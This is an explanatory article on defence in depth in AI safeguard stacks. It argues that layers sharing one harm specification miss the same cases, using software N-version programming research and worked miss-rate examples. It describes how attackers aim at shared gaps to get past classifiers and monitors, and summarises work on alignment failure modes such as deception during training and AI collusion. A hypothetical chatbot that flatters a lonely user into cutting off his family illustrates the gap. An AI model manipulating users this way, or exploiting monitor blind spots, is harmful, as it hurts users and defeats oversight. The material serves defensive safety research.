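# Diverse specifications versus diverse implementations in AI safeguard stacks

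## What is the difference between using different models and using different specifications?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several protections against harmful use. Together, the protections for one system form its safeguard stack, and each is a layer. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that label a user's prompt or the model's reply as safe or unsafe during the conversation. A classifier that is itself a language model is called a guard model. Developers also run monitors, which search whole conversations, or many at once, for misuse that no single message would reveal.

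Real stacks look much like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a July 2026 model family, lists safety training, classifiers that track the model's internal activity as it generates an answer, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated checks across conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists similar safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

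Developers stack layers of safeguards because each layer misses some harmful requests. On refusal training, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, which use prompts that get round a model's safeguards. That layer's miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, was therefore 8.5% on that test. Making a layer stricter raises its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Anthropic, for example, deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign.

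Engineers call this stacking of safeguards defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", arranged so that the others still work if one fails. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw the slices as training, deployment, monitoring after release and, last, society's ability to absorb the damage. The key measure for the whole stack is its joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. That rate depends heavily on how independent the layers are, and it is easy to build in the wrong kind of independence.

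### Two things a designer can vary

For each layer, a designer chooses an implementation and a specification. The implementation is who or what does the checking, including the model, vendor, training method and code. The specification is what the layer should catch. It may be a policy text, a guide for the people who label training data, or a set of rules. Very often it is a harm taxonomy, which is a written list of harm categories with definitions.

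Anthropic has published a specification of this kind for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It sorts requests into prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk uses such as penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts that look for weaknesses), low-risk uses such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. It also lists topics outside the classifiers' scope, such as game cheating and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic notes that separate classifiers block some of these and that it does not consider others harmful. The specification does not depend on which model enforces it, so another company's model or human moderators could work from the same text.

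The reverse arrangement, many implementations of one specification, is also easy to find. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used one guard model, Llama Guard 3, to label about 97,000 prompts. The labels followed seven categories that the researchers derived from the twelve hazards of AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. They then trained small classifiers of four quite different architectures, from simple word-based ones to generative language models, to reproduce the labels. A company could stack all four and describe the result as diverse. But the researchers had deliberately left elections and disinformation out of the seven categories, so none of the four has a label for them. (The classifiers also learned from a single teacher, which is a further reason to expect shared mistakes.)

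Safeguard layers have implementation diversity if they use different models or methods but follow the same specification of what to catch, and specification diversity if they follow different specifications. In practice, a deployer can often change the specification without retraining the model, because many guard models are policy-conditioned, meaning they take the taxonomy of what to catch as part of their input.

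Safety engineers have a related idea called functional diversity, in which protections monitor different signals or do different jobs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov's *Mitigating potential deviations* describes a golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi that measures distance with both a stereo camera and LIDAR, a laser-based sensor. Two neural networks interpreting the same camera image would be a weaker safeguard, since glare in the lens could make both fail.

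### One conversation through three layers

A hypothetical company runs a companion chatbot and uses one list of twelve harm categories for all its safeguards: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice (medical, legal or financial), and sexual content. Vendor A supplies the chatbot, trained to refuse requests in these categories. Vendor B supplies a classifier that checks each user message, and vendor C supplies a monitor that reviews complete transcripts every night. The vendors share no code, staff or training data, but all three systems implement the same specification, the company's list.

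Daniel, who is 24 and new in town, talks to a chatbot every evening. He tells it that his sister has invited him for the weekend and that he feels tired. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, replies that his sister has never really understood him and that he always seems calmer when it is just the two of them. He asks for help declining politely. Over three weeks the chatbot helps him write similar messages to two friends and his football team, and by the end he talks to nobody else, a harm that any friend reading the conversations would see.

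Vendor B's classifier compares "help me tell my sister I can't come" with the twelve categories and correctly returns "safe". Vendor A's model has learned to refuse requests like those in the list, and a polite note to a sister resembles none of them, so it writes the note. The note's remarks about her are not hate and make no false factual claim that could count as defamation, and Daniel has said nothing about hurting himself. Vendor C's monitor has the most information of the three because it can see all three weeks. But it can only answer with one of twelve codes or "safe", and no code fits, so it returns "safe".

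An auditor who checked all three verdicts against the list would mark them correct. The company's tests would also miss the problem if they drew cases from the same twelve categories, because they wouldn't include a conversation like Daniel's. Replacing vendor C with a vendor D wouldn't help if D also applied the list correctly. The stack would first have a real chance of catching such a conversation if the company gave only the monitor an extra category, for replies that urge a user to cut off family and friends.

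Vendor A's model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it might refuse to isolate a lonely man even if the specification has no category for that harm. In that case, a difference in implementation would cover a gap in the specification. But nobody trained or tested the model for this, so nobody knows how often it happens.

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examines a real counterpart to Daniel's case. It audited 174 categories from 17 published taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 defined clearly enough to classify, none covers a child telling a chatbot that someone else is hurting them. The study also tested six consumer chatbots on five scripted disclosures. In one script the child reports violence and then takes it back; three of the chatbots went on treating the report as significant and three accepted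 the retraction. The test was small, with thirty responses in all, and a company's internal list may be wider than its published one. Still, an even split is roughly what one would expect if the models had no rule for the case.

### Why layers miss the same case

Safeguard layers have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. These failures have three causes, which need different fixes.

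The cause in Daniel's case is that the specification does not mention the harm. How much such an omission limits a layer's coverage depends on how its developers made the training data. Real conversations may include a few examples of unlisted harms, but data generated from the taxonomy is much less likely to. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model built on generated data, acknowledges that the taxonomy's level of detail sets the limit on what such a guard can cover.

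The next cause is a specification that covers the subject but is vaguely worded or permits something it should forbid. Suppose the chatbot had told Daniel to skip his therapy session. The phrase "specialised advice" leaves unclear whether that counts as medical advice, and three vendors could each choose the convenient reading. Anthropic acknowledges a harder version of the problem in its document. An authorised security tester and a criminal may ask for the same break-in steps, and the request may not reveal who is asking or with what permission. For now, Anthropic aims to block both. The pattern is familiar from N-version programming, a long-standing software practice in which several teams write the same program separately. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the exercise with 48 AI-written programs and traced many of the shared failures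 to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

These two causes make up the specification gap: the harmful cases that a specification does not name or wrongly permits.

Recognition fails when the layers miss a harm that is on the list and clearly defined. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) isolates one mechanism by rewriting harmful requests in more and less explicit language while keeping the intent. Both the chat model and the monitors around it treated explicit wording as the sign of harm, so mildly worded requests tended to get past both. Shifting one guard model's internal activity along the direction that encodes explicitness was enough to change its verdict. Further training on the rewrites narrowed the gap but somewhat worsened the handling of harmless text. Most of the experiments used a single chat model, so the size of the effect in other models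 is uncertain.

Switching vendors should help most with failed recognition, since a different model may notice what the first one missed. Even then, the gain is smaller than the number of vendors suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Bloomfield and colleagues offer an explanation from conventional software, where separate developers make similar mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

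Having two careful people apply the specification to the conversation as written usually shows why the layers missed it. If both let the conversation through, the specification omits the harm or permits it. If they disagree, the specification is ambiguous. If both flag the conversation immediately, the specification is fine and the layers need better models.

### Dung and Mai on shared failure modes

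The question of whether safeguards fail together applies to alignment techniques as well as harm lists. Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) start from the Swiss cheese picture and consider ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten would almost never fail at once if their failures were independent, but they would do so a tenth of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

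Their method is to take seven techniques and seven failure modes and argue, pair by pair, whether the technique is vulnerable. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. The seven are:

- a safety tax, meaning a cost in money or performance so high that developers skip the technique;
- very advanced or suddenly jumping AI capabilities;
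- deception, where a model pretends during training to share its developers' goals;
- collusion between AI systems;
- emergent misalignment, where narrow training on something like insecure code produces bad behaviour in many other areas;
- evaluation difficulty, where judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- dangerous generalisation from training to new situations.

| Technique | Idea | Failure modes, according to the authors' table |
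|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs and training favours the high-rated ones | Capabilities, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written rules | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
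| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human judge picks the winner | Capabilities, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers locate and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Safety tax; capabilities and collusion unclear |
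| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, and training builds the combined skill into them | Safety tax, generalisation |

The three cheap techniques that fit today's training methods, listed at the top of the table, fail under nearly the same conditions. On this analysis, replacing the human rater with an AI removes none of the five weaknesses and adds a sixth. Apart from representation engineering, the techniques with the fewest confirmed weaknesses are the two expensive ones. Dung and Mai call those two promising on paper, but they doubt that private AI companies will accept the safety tax and risk falling behind. They also see a potentially large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, because together the two would prevent almost all of the failure modes. However, they add that nobody yet knows whether debate works in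 practice.

The paper presents this analysis as exploratory, and it rests on existing literature rather than new experiments. A yes-or-no mark cannot show how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated, and a different choice of seven failure modes could produce a different picture. The individual marks are also debatable, and the paper's prose disagrees with its table in several places. The prose treats deception and collusion as risks for iterated amplification, but the table marks neither as a failure mode. The prose also counts advanced capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table leaves open. One passage says that dangerous generalisation is not a failure mode of representation engineering, but the table marks it as one.

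Dung and Mai's analysis is also limited to training and design. They set monitoring aside, so the analysis would not cover vendor B's classifier or vendor C's monitor, and none of their seven failure modes is a harm missing from the written rules. Their concept of a failure mode could still include one. They distinguish failure modes specific to a narrow family of similar techniques from general ones, which can affect techniques with very different technical implementations, and they consider the general kind much more worrying. A harm missing from a list that all three vendors' models share fits the general kind.

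## Why can adding more models not remove a gap in the shared specification?

A second safeguard adds little if it fails whenever the first one does, as Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques showed. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to gain reliability by having two teams write the same program separately. If each version fails once in a thousand uses, the two cannot be relied on to fail together only once in a million. The mathematics behind this result also applies to safeguards, with a layer letting a harmful request through in place of a program giving a wrong answer.

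### Separate teams, shared difficulties

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification, and treated building a version as drawing one of them at random. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that get x wrong. For safeguards, x is a harmful case and θ(x) is the chance that a layer built to the company's policy misses it, whichever vendor builds it.

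Take one case x and two layers whose builders never spoke to each other. Each layer misses x with chance θ(x), so both miss it with chance θ(x)². For that one case the layers really are independent. But nobody knows which case will arrive next, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful cases, with common cases counting for more. If E stands for that average, a single layer's miss rate is E[θ], and the joint miss rate of two layers is

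E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two miss rates. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from case to case. Because it is never negative, the product is the lowest joint miss rate that two separately built layers can expect on average. They reach it only if every harmful case is equally hard to catch, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

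If one safeguard layer misses a case, the case is probably a hard one, so the next layer is more likely to miss it too. The same effect occurs with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If someone picks one set at random for both coins, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. A tail on one coin is evidence that the 60% conditions apply, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

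Multiplying two programs' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together by more when failures are concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows this with a toy system of five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so multiplication predicts that a pair will fail together about 0.0034% of the time. The true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher, because almost all the failures fall on two inputs that most of the programs get wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same kind of clustering in 27 real programs in a well-known 1986 experiment.

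### The floor

Extra versions can still help a great deal if no input causes most of them to fail. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they used hypothetical distributions. In one of them, only 10% of programs fail on the hardest input, and a system that takes a majority vote can reach any reliability target with enough versions. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with the five it would take if failures were independent.

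In a specification gap, by contrast, θ is close to 1 for every version that follows the policy faithfully. With n layers, the joint miss rate is E[θⁿ]. As the company adds layers, θⁿ shrinks towards zero for cases where θ is below 1 but stays at 1 where θ = 1, so the joint miss rate falls towards the share of harmful cases with θ = 1. Better models reach this floor sooner because they make fewer mistakes on the cases the policy covers, but they can't go below it.

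The formula includes the gap only if someone judges misses by whether harm occurred. None of the three layers in Daniel's conversation made an error when judged against the company's list.

The floor also depends on how the layers combine. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a majority vote, so their floor comes from every input that at least half of the programs get wrong. In another of their hypothetical distributions, adding versions could never bring the failure rate below five in a million. A safeguard stack usually lets any single layer block a request, which is more forgiving than a majority vote because only the cases that every layer misses get through.

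### Changing the method

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that all versions come out of the same process. Suppose team A and team B use different development methods, so that each has its own function, θA(x) and θB(x). The joint failure rate becomes

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero when there is no such relation. It is negative when A's hard cases tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails less often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. In principle, the pair would never fail if at least one of the two methods always succeeded on every case. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They expected it to be positive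 in practice, though smaller than when both teams work the same way.

A layer's "method" includes its model, its training data and its policy. Switching the model changes θ on the cases the policy covers. One vendor's model may make more errors on slang and another's on very long conversations, so using both lowers the covariance. But inside the gap, θA and θB both stay near 1 as long as both layers follow the same text. To lower the covariance there, the company has to change what at least one layer is designed to detect.

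Safety engineers reached a similar view from experience. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, identifies the specification as the major cause of faults shared by separately written programs. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, report a general opinion that the really threatening mistakes arise in requirements and high-level specifications, so diversity helps most when introduced early. They broadly agree, but note that aircraft makers still need different microprocessors in their redundant computers, because they buy complex chips full of bugs that high-level choices cannot guard against. By the same reasoning, a deployer with two good policies would still want two vendors, in case one vendor's model has a defect.

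Neither formula gives a number for an actual stack. Estimating θ for a given case would mean building many layers to the same policy and running them all on that case. The results are also averages over all the layers a process might have produced, so a particular pair may do much better or much worse. Only testing the assembled layers on the same harmful cases can show how well they work together.

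### A 5% gap, worked through

Suppose a company's policy doesn't cover 5% of the harmful cases that reach its system, and every layer misses all of them. Each layer also misses 10% of the remaining cases, independently of the other layers. These figures are invented.

One layer misses the 5% of harmful cases that fall in the gap and a tenth of the other 95%, for a total of 14.5%. A second layer from another vendor, working from the same policy, cuts the 9.5% to 0.95% but still misses the 5%, so the two together miss 5.95%. A third brings the total to 5.10%. Multiplying the single-layer miss rate would give 2.10% for two layers and 0.30% for three. A company relying on that calculation would expect three layers to miss 3 in every thousand harmful cases, but they would miss 51. Nearly all of those 51 are gap cases, so adding more layers that work from the same policy would make almost no difference.

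Now give the second layer a policy of its own. It is no better than the original: it also leaves out 5% of harmful cases, but only 2 of those 5 percentage points are the same ones. The harmful cases now divide as follows:

- 2% lie outside both policies, and both layers miss all of them, which adds 2.00%.
- 3% lie outside only the original policy. The second layer misses a tenth of these, which adds 0.30%.
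- 3% lie outside only the new policy, which adds another 0.30%.
- 92% lie inside both policies, and both layers miss a hundredth of them, which adds 0.92%.

The total is 3.52%, so two layers with different, equally flawed policies do better than any number of layers that share one. If the two gaps were independent, they would overlap by a quarter of a percentage point and the pair would miss 2.10%, the product of the two layers' miss rates. If the gaps did not overlap at all, the pair would miss 1.90%, a small example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible.

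Giving the second layer a new policy could help even if that policy were much harder to apply accurately. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second version can be very different from the first and still make the pair worse if it is unreliable enough. But here, the second layer could miss almost 30% of the cases its own policy covers before the pair did worse than two layers on the original policy. Used alone, such a layer would miss about a third of all harmful cases.

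If the company knows which harms it left out, it can add them to the shared policy, and two layers then miss just 1%. Correcting the shared policy improves every layer at once, and no arrangement of flawed policies in the example gets close to 1%. The case for different policies therefore depends on omissions that nobody has noticed yet.

### How much two separately written policies overlap

The 2-point overlap was an assumption, and the whole benefit depends on it. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the earlier models to versions whose development is not fully isolated. The paper treats a specification's wording and errors as a random influence on every version built from it, because nobody knows before the specification exists which mistakes it will contain.

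If 30% of competent policy writers would forget about chatbots that isolate their users, and a layer misses any harm its policy omits, then two layers that share one policy have a 30% chance of both missing this harm. If two writers work independently on separate policies, the chance is 30% of 30%, or 9%. Salako and Strigini prove more generally that when two versions come from matched processes, replacing one shared influence with two independent ones drawn from the same distribution never raises the expected joint failure rate. This assumes that nothing else changes. Deleting something the versions share, such as a round of testing, can make each version, and the pair, worse.

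That 9% applies to one harm. Across many harms, Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies to policy writers. Almost every writer remembers bomb-making, but nearly all of them forget certain other harms, so the gaps in two separately written policies will overlap more than chance would predict. The example therefore uses 2 points of overlap instead of the quarter of a point that independent gaps would give. If both writers began from the same public taxonomy, the overlap could easily be 4 points out of 5, and the second policy would help very little.

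### When layers catch harms that nobody listed

The weakest premise so far is that every layer misses every gap case. A model such as Daniel's chatbot might refuse something its policy never mentions. Suppose instead that each layer misses only 80% of the gap cases, independently of the others. The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

| Stack | Every layer misses all gap cases | Each layer misses 80% of gap cases |
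|---|---|---|
| One layer | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Two layers, same policy | 5.95% | 4.15% |
| Three layers, same policy | 5.10% | 2.66% |
| Two layers, gaps sharing 2 of 5 points | 3.52% | 2.68% |
| Two layers, independent gaps | 2.10% | 1.82% |

Extra models now help. Three layers on one policy do as well as two layers on different policies, and ten layers on one policy would lower the joint miss rate to about 0.5%. The rate no longer has a floor, but it falls slowly. Each new layer removes a fifth of the remaining misses inside the gap and nine-tenths of those outside it. A company that finds it easier to add a model than to write a second policy could reasonably add the model.

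The 80% figure could describe two different situations, however. Each layer might have an 80% chance of missing any given gap case, as the table assumes. Or every model might miss the same four-fifths of the gap cases and catch the rest. A single layer misses 13.5% of all cases either way. But three layers miss 2.66% in the first situation and about 4.1% in the second, where adding layers again cannot bring the miss rate below 4%.

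*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) draws much the same distinction for models trained on a single dataset. Some errors come from the randomness of training and can be fixed by training again, but others come from what the dataset lacks. If it contains nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person, however accurate the models are overall. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold note that where a single training run is certain to err, no procedure can make it unlikely that all the models fail together without additional information. For a safeguard stack, that information could be a different policy or examples of the missing harm. A developer can tell which kind of error a stack has by running several layers on the same gap cases and checking whether they miss the same ones.

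A majority vote can also waste the benefit of partial generalisation. Suppose the company blocks a request only when two of its three layers flag it, to limit false alarms. If each layer misses 80% of gap cases, the vote misses almost 90% of them. The stack as a whole then misses 7.14% of harmful cases, compared with 2.66% when any layer can block. Adding more voters lowers that total towards 5% but not below it. This limit is Eckhardt and Lee's majority-vote floor. When each layer is more likely than not to miss a case, adding voters makes the stack more likely to miss it.

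The argument against simply adding models is therefore weak when the gap is small or when layers generalise well beyond their policy in different ways. If each layer misses 10% of cases inside the policy, the gap is 0.5% and the layers do not generalise, a third layer on the same policy still cuts the joint miss rate from 1.50% to 0.60%, so it may be worth having. The argument is strong when the gap is larger than what the layers jointly miss inside the policy and they apply the policy literally, as with the four small classifiers that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained with no label for election disinformation. At the same 10% miss rate, a 5% gap already accounts for most of the misses once there are two layers.

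### Attackers do not pick cases at random

All these figures average over harmful cases that arrive at fixed frequencies, but an attacker chooses the case and will look for weaknesses the layers share. Critics of applying defence in depth to AI argue that correlations measured on ordinary traffic matter little when an intelligent opponent can make layers fail together that would seldom do so by chance.

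The 5.10% miss rate in the example does not predict how often a determined attacker would succeed. If attackers learn where the gap is and half of all harmful requests then fall inside it, three layers that share the same policy miss just over 50% of harmful requests. Attackers can also get past the layers with requests the policy does cover, by rephrasing a request until some version passes every layer.

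Although an adversary makes average miss rates unreliable, it makes the shared gap matter more. If each rephrasing had an independent chance of getting past each layer, an attacker asking for something the policy covers would need about ten attempts against one layer, a hundred against two and a thousand against three. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would need fewer. An attacker asking for something inside the gap needs one attempt, however many layers there are. If each layer generalises enough to catch a fifth of gap cases, three layers raise that to about two attempts, even though the same generalisation cut the joint miss rate on average traffic almost in half.

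Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had already defended using probability to describe deliberate attacks. They argue that although the attacker may know exactly what he is doing, the system's owner does not know what will arrive next or when, and the probabilities describe that uncertainty. They concede that attack frequencies will change after someone discovers a hole, because others may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it. They apply Littlewood and Miller's formula to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of a break-in, and recommend measuring misses separately for each category of attack, because the attackers control the mix. Within a category, the pair can never miss more than the better detector misses alone, whether or not the two detectors' errors are independent.

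An attacker who knows the original policy's gap and sends every request into it gets all of them through a stack whose layers share that policy. If the second layer has the different policy from the example, 46% get through, made up of the two-fifths that fall in the overlap between the gaps and a tenth of the rest. An attacker who knows both policies will aim at the overlap and always succeed. The second policy therefore forces the attacker to learn more and leaves a smaller gap to aim at, but it doesn't close the gap completely. None of this depends on how often each case normally arrives, since the chance that both layers miss a particular case x is θA(x) × θB(x) whoever sends it.

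The objection also doesn't apply to harms that need no attacker. Daniel was not trying to get past any safeguards. How often a chatbot talks people like him out of seeing their families depends on the chatbot and its users, and a company can estimate that rate by reading a random sample of conversations. The averages apply to such harms without adjustment.

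## What did software and reactor engineers find when they varied programs and specifications?

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how failures cluster, but engineers had been running experiments on separately written programs since the late 1970s. The idea came from Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, who proposed N-version programming in 1977. A customer gives one specification to N teams, who must not talk to each other while writing their programs. All N programs receive the same input, and another program, the voter, compares their outputs and releases the majority answer. With three programs, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two get that input right.

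The practice spread to systems where a failure could kill people. Airbus used two programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Avizienis hoped that voting might let developers skip extensive testing, which would lower costs while raising reliability, but this depended on the programs seldom failing together.

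### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption statistically, using a simplified anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

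Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all from the same requirements document. Knight and Leveson required each program to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

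Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a program rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern, since every common fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson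 (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later found that even unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs could cause failures on the same inputs, because certain inputs are special cases that cause trouble at several points in the solution.

Avizienis and three of his former students called the experiment's programming process casual and its testing inadequate, and they thought its six-page specification described too small a problem to allow much diversity. In their own flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

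In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA researchers had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, so the programs had nearly the same design. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had by then run a similar test on 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. It doesn't rule out that a more careful process would reduce the number of shared faults, and nobody had run a controlled comparison to test this.

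Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 for one program to 4 in 100,000 for a group of three. Littlewood and colleagues also see clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one, but they note that there is no agreement on how much more.

### The faults that testing leaves behind

Knight and Leveson's requirements document was unusually clear because another team had used an earlier version and found its ambiguities. They judged that it caused none of the shared faults. In the experiments in Bishop's review that started from rougher documents, some shared faults did come from the documents.

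In the KFK experiment, three teams used three programming languages to write software for a reactor trip, which is an emergency shutdown. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 but only 2 of the 12 from the specification, so specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault. Most of the problems came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, which programmers had to interpret.

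Testing probably misses such faults because testers work from the same document or the same understanding of the problem as the programmers. In a second experiment, the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), for example, researchers corrected their programs until they considered them perfect. When they later compared these with a new set of programs, they found a fault that the "perfect" ones shared and traced it to an incorrect acceptance test.

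PODS is the extreme case of specification-related faults in Bishop's review. Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. When the researchers ran the three programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. But only two of these faults appeared in two programs, and another five appeared in one program each because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently.

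A defect in a shared specification therefore doesn't always produce a shared failure. Where the text is ambiguous, separate readers may interpret it differently, and comparing their programs then exposes the problem. The category "specialised advice" in Daniel's case might be an example, if one vendor's model includes therapy and another's leaves it out. Comparing programs gives no such protection when an instruction is clear but wrong.

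The 20 NASA programs fall between these cases. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Bishop's figures for the same programs show that the benefit of voting depended greatly on which programs were grouped. Between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while one group in ten reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less.

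Careful management of a single specification can remove much of this trouble. In a 1993 flight-control experiment with 15 programs, teams sent their questions to a coordinator, who broadcast every correction to all of them and checked that they had acted on it. No specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The initial specification was also better, with each team asking an average of 11 questions, compared with about 150 in the NASA experiment. But this method only works when programmers notice that something is unclear, and they have no reason to ask about a hazard that the specification never mentions.

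### Three specifications by one author

In 1983, Kelly and Avizienis varied the specification itself. They described one problem in English, in a design language called PDL that resembles program code, and in OBJ, a formal mathematical notation. Programmers then wrote 18 programs from the three specifications.

The gain was small. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 27% for single programs on 100 test inputs, and 20% for groups of three. They warn that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, so the rates are hard to compare with those of other experiments. A more basic problem is that the same person wrote all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson describe their independence as "syntactic only". A requirement that this author forgot would be missing from the English, PDL and OBJ versions.

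Littlewood and Strigini considered this experiment and PODS, which had used two specifications, and saw no clear basis for expecting different notations to do much better than separate teams alone. They found some evidence that notation affects how people think. In a 1992 experiment, programs written from one formal specification tended to share details that programs from the other specifications lacked, although the investigators couldn't say why. Similarly, rewriting one harm list as a prompt for one guard model and a labelling guide for another may change how each layer interprets the list, but both layers still get the same list.

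Voas and Kassab (1997), in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, deliberately introduced errors into five student-written programs for controlling the traffic lights at one junction. All five were built to the same specification, which had eleven key instructions, such as when to give eastbound traffic a red light. To imitate a mistake in one instruction, Voas and Kassab altered the value that one program computed for it by a random amount, then made the same alteration at the matching place in the other four. Any differences between the programs' original values remained. They then checked whether the voter's decision had changed.

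In 69% of the experiment's 5,610 test cases, a majority of the programs agreed before any alteration. The simulated error changed the decision in 23% of those, or about 890 cases. The instruction for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive, partly because several programmers had struggled with cars arriving at two sensors at once.

An error that all five programs shared often had no effect on the output. This is only weakly reassuring, because the programs were a toy example and couldn't reach a majority in almost a third of the cases even without an added error. Voas and Kassab also explain that their method can't easily simulate an incomplete specification, because it works by altering a line of code and a missing instruction has no line to alter. Their 23% therefore doesn't apply to harms missing from a list.

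In *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, Voas, Ghosh and colleagues (1997) planted unrelated programming errors in three other traffic-light programs, written by University of Maryland students. Programs A and B had the most similar code and produced the same wrong output 156 times. Programs A and C looked much less alike but did so 631 times, largely because both set their starting values in a similar way. Visible differences between two programs are thus a poor guide to whether they will fail together.

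### The 1986 experiment with AI coding agents

Such experiments were rare partly because writing 27 programs was expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, have made it cheap. In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using agents instead of students and the 1986 document word for word.

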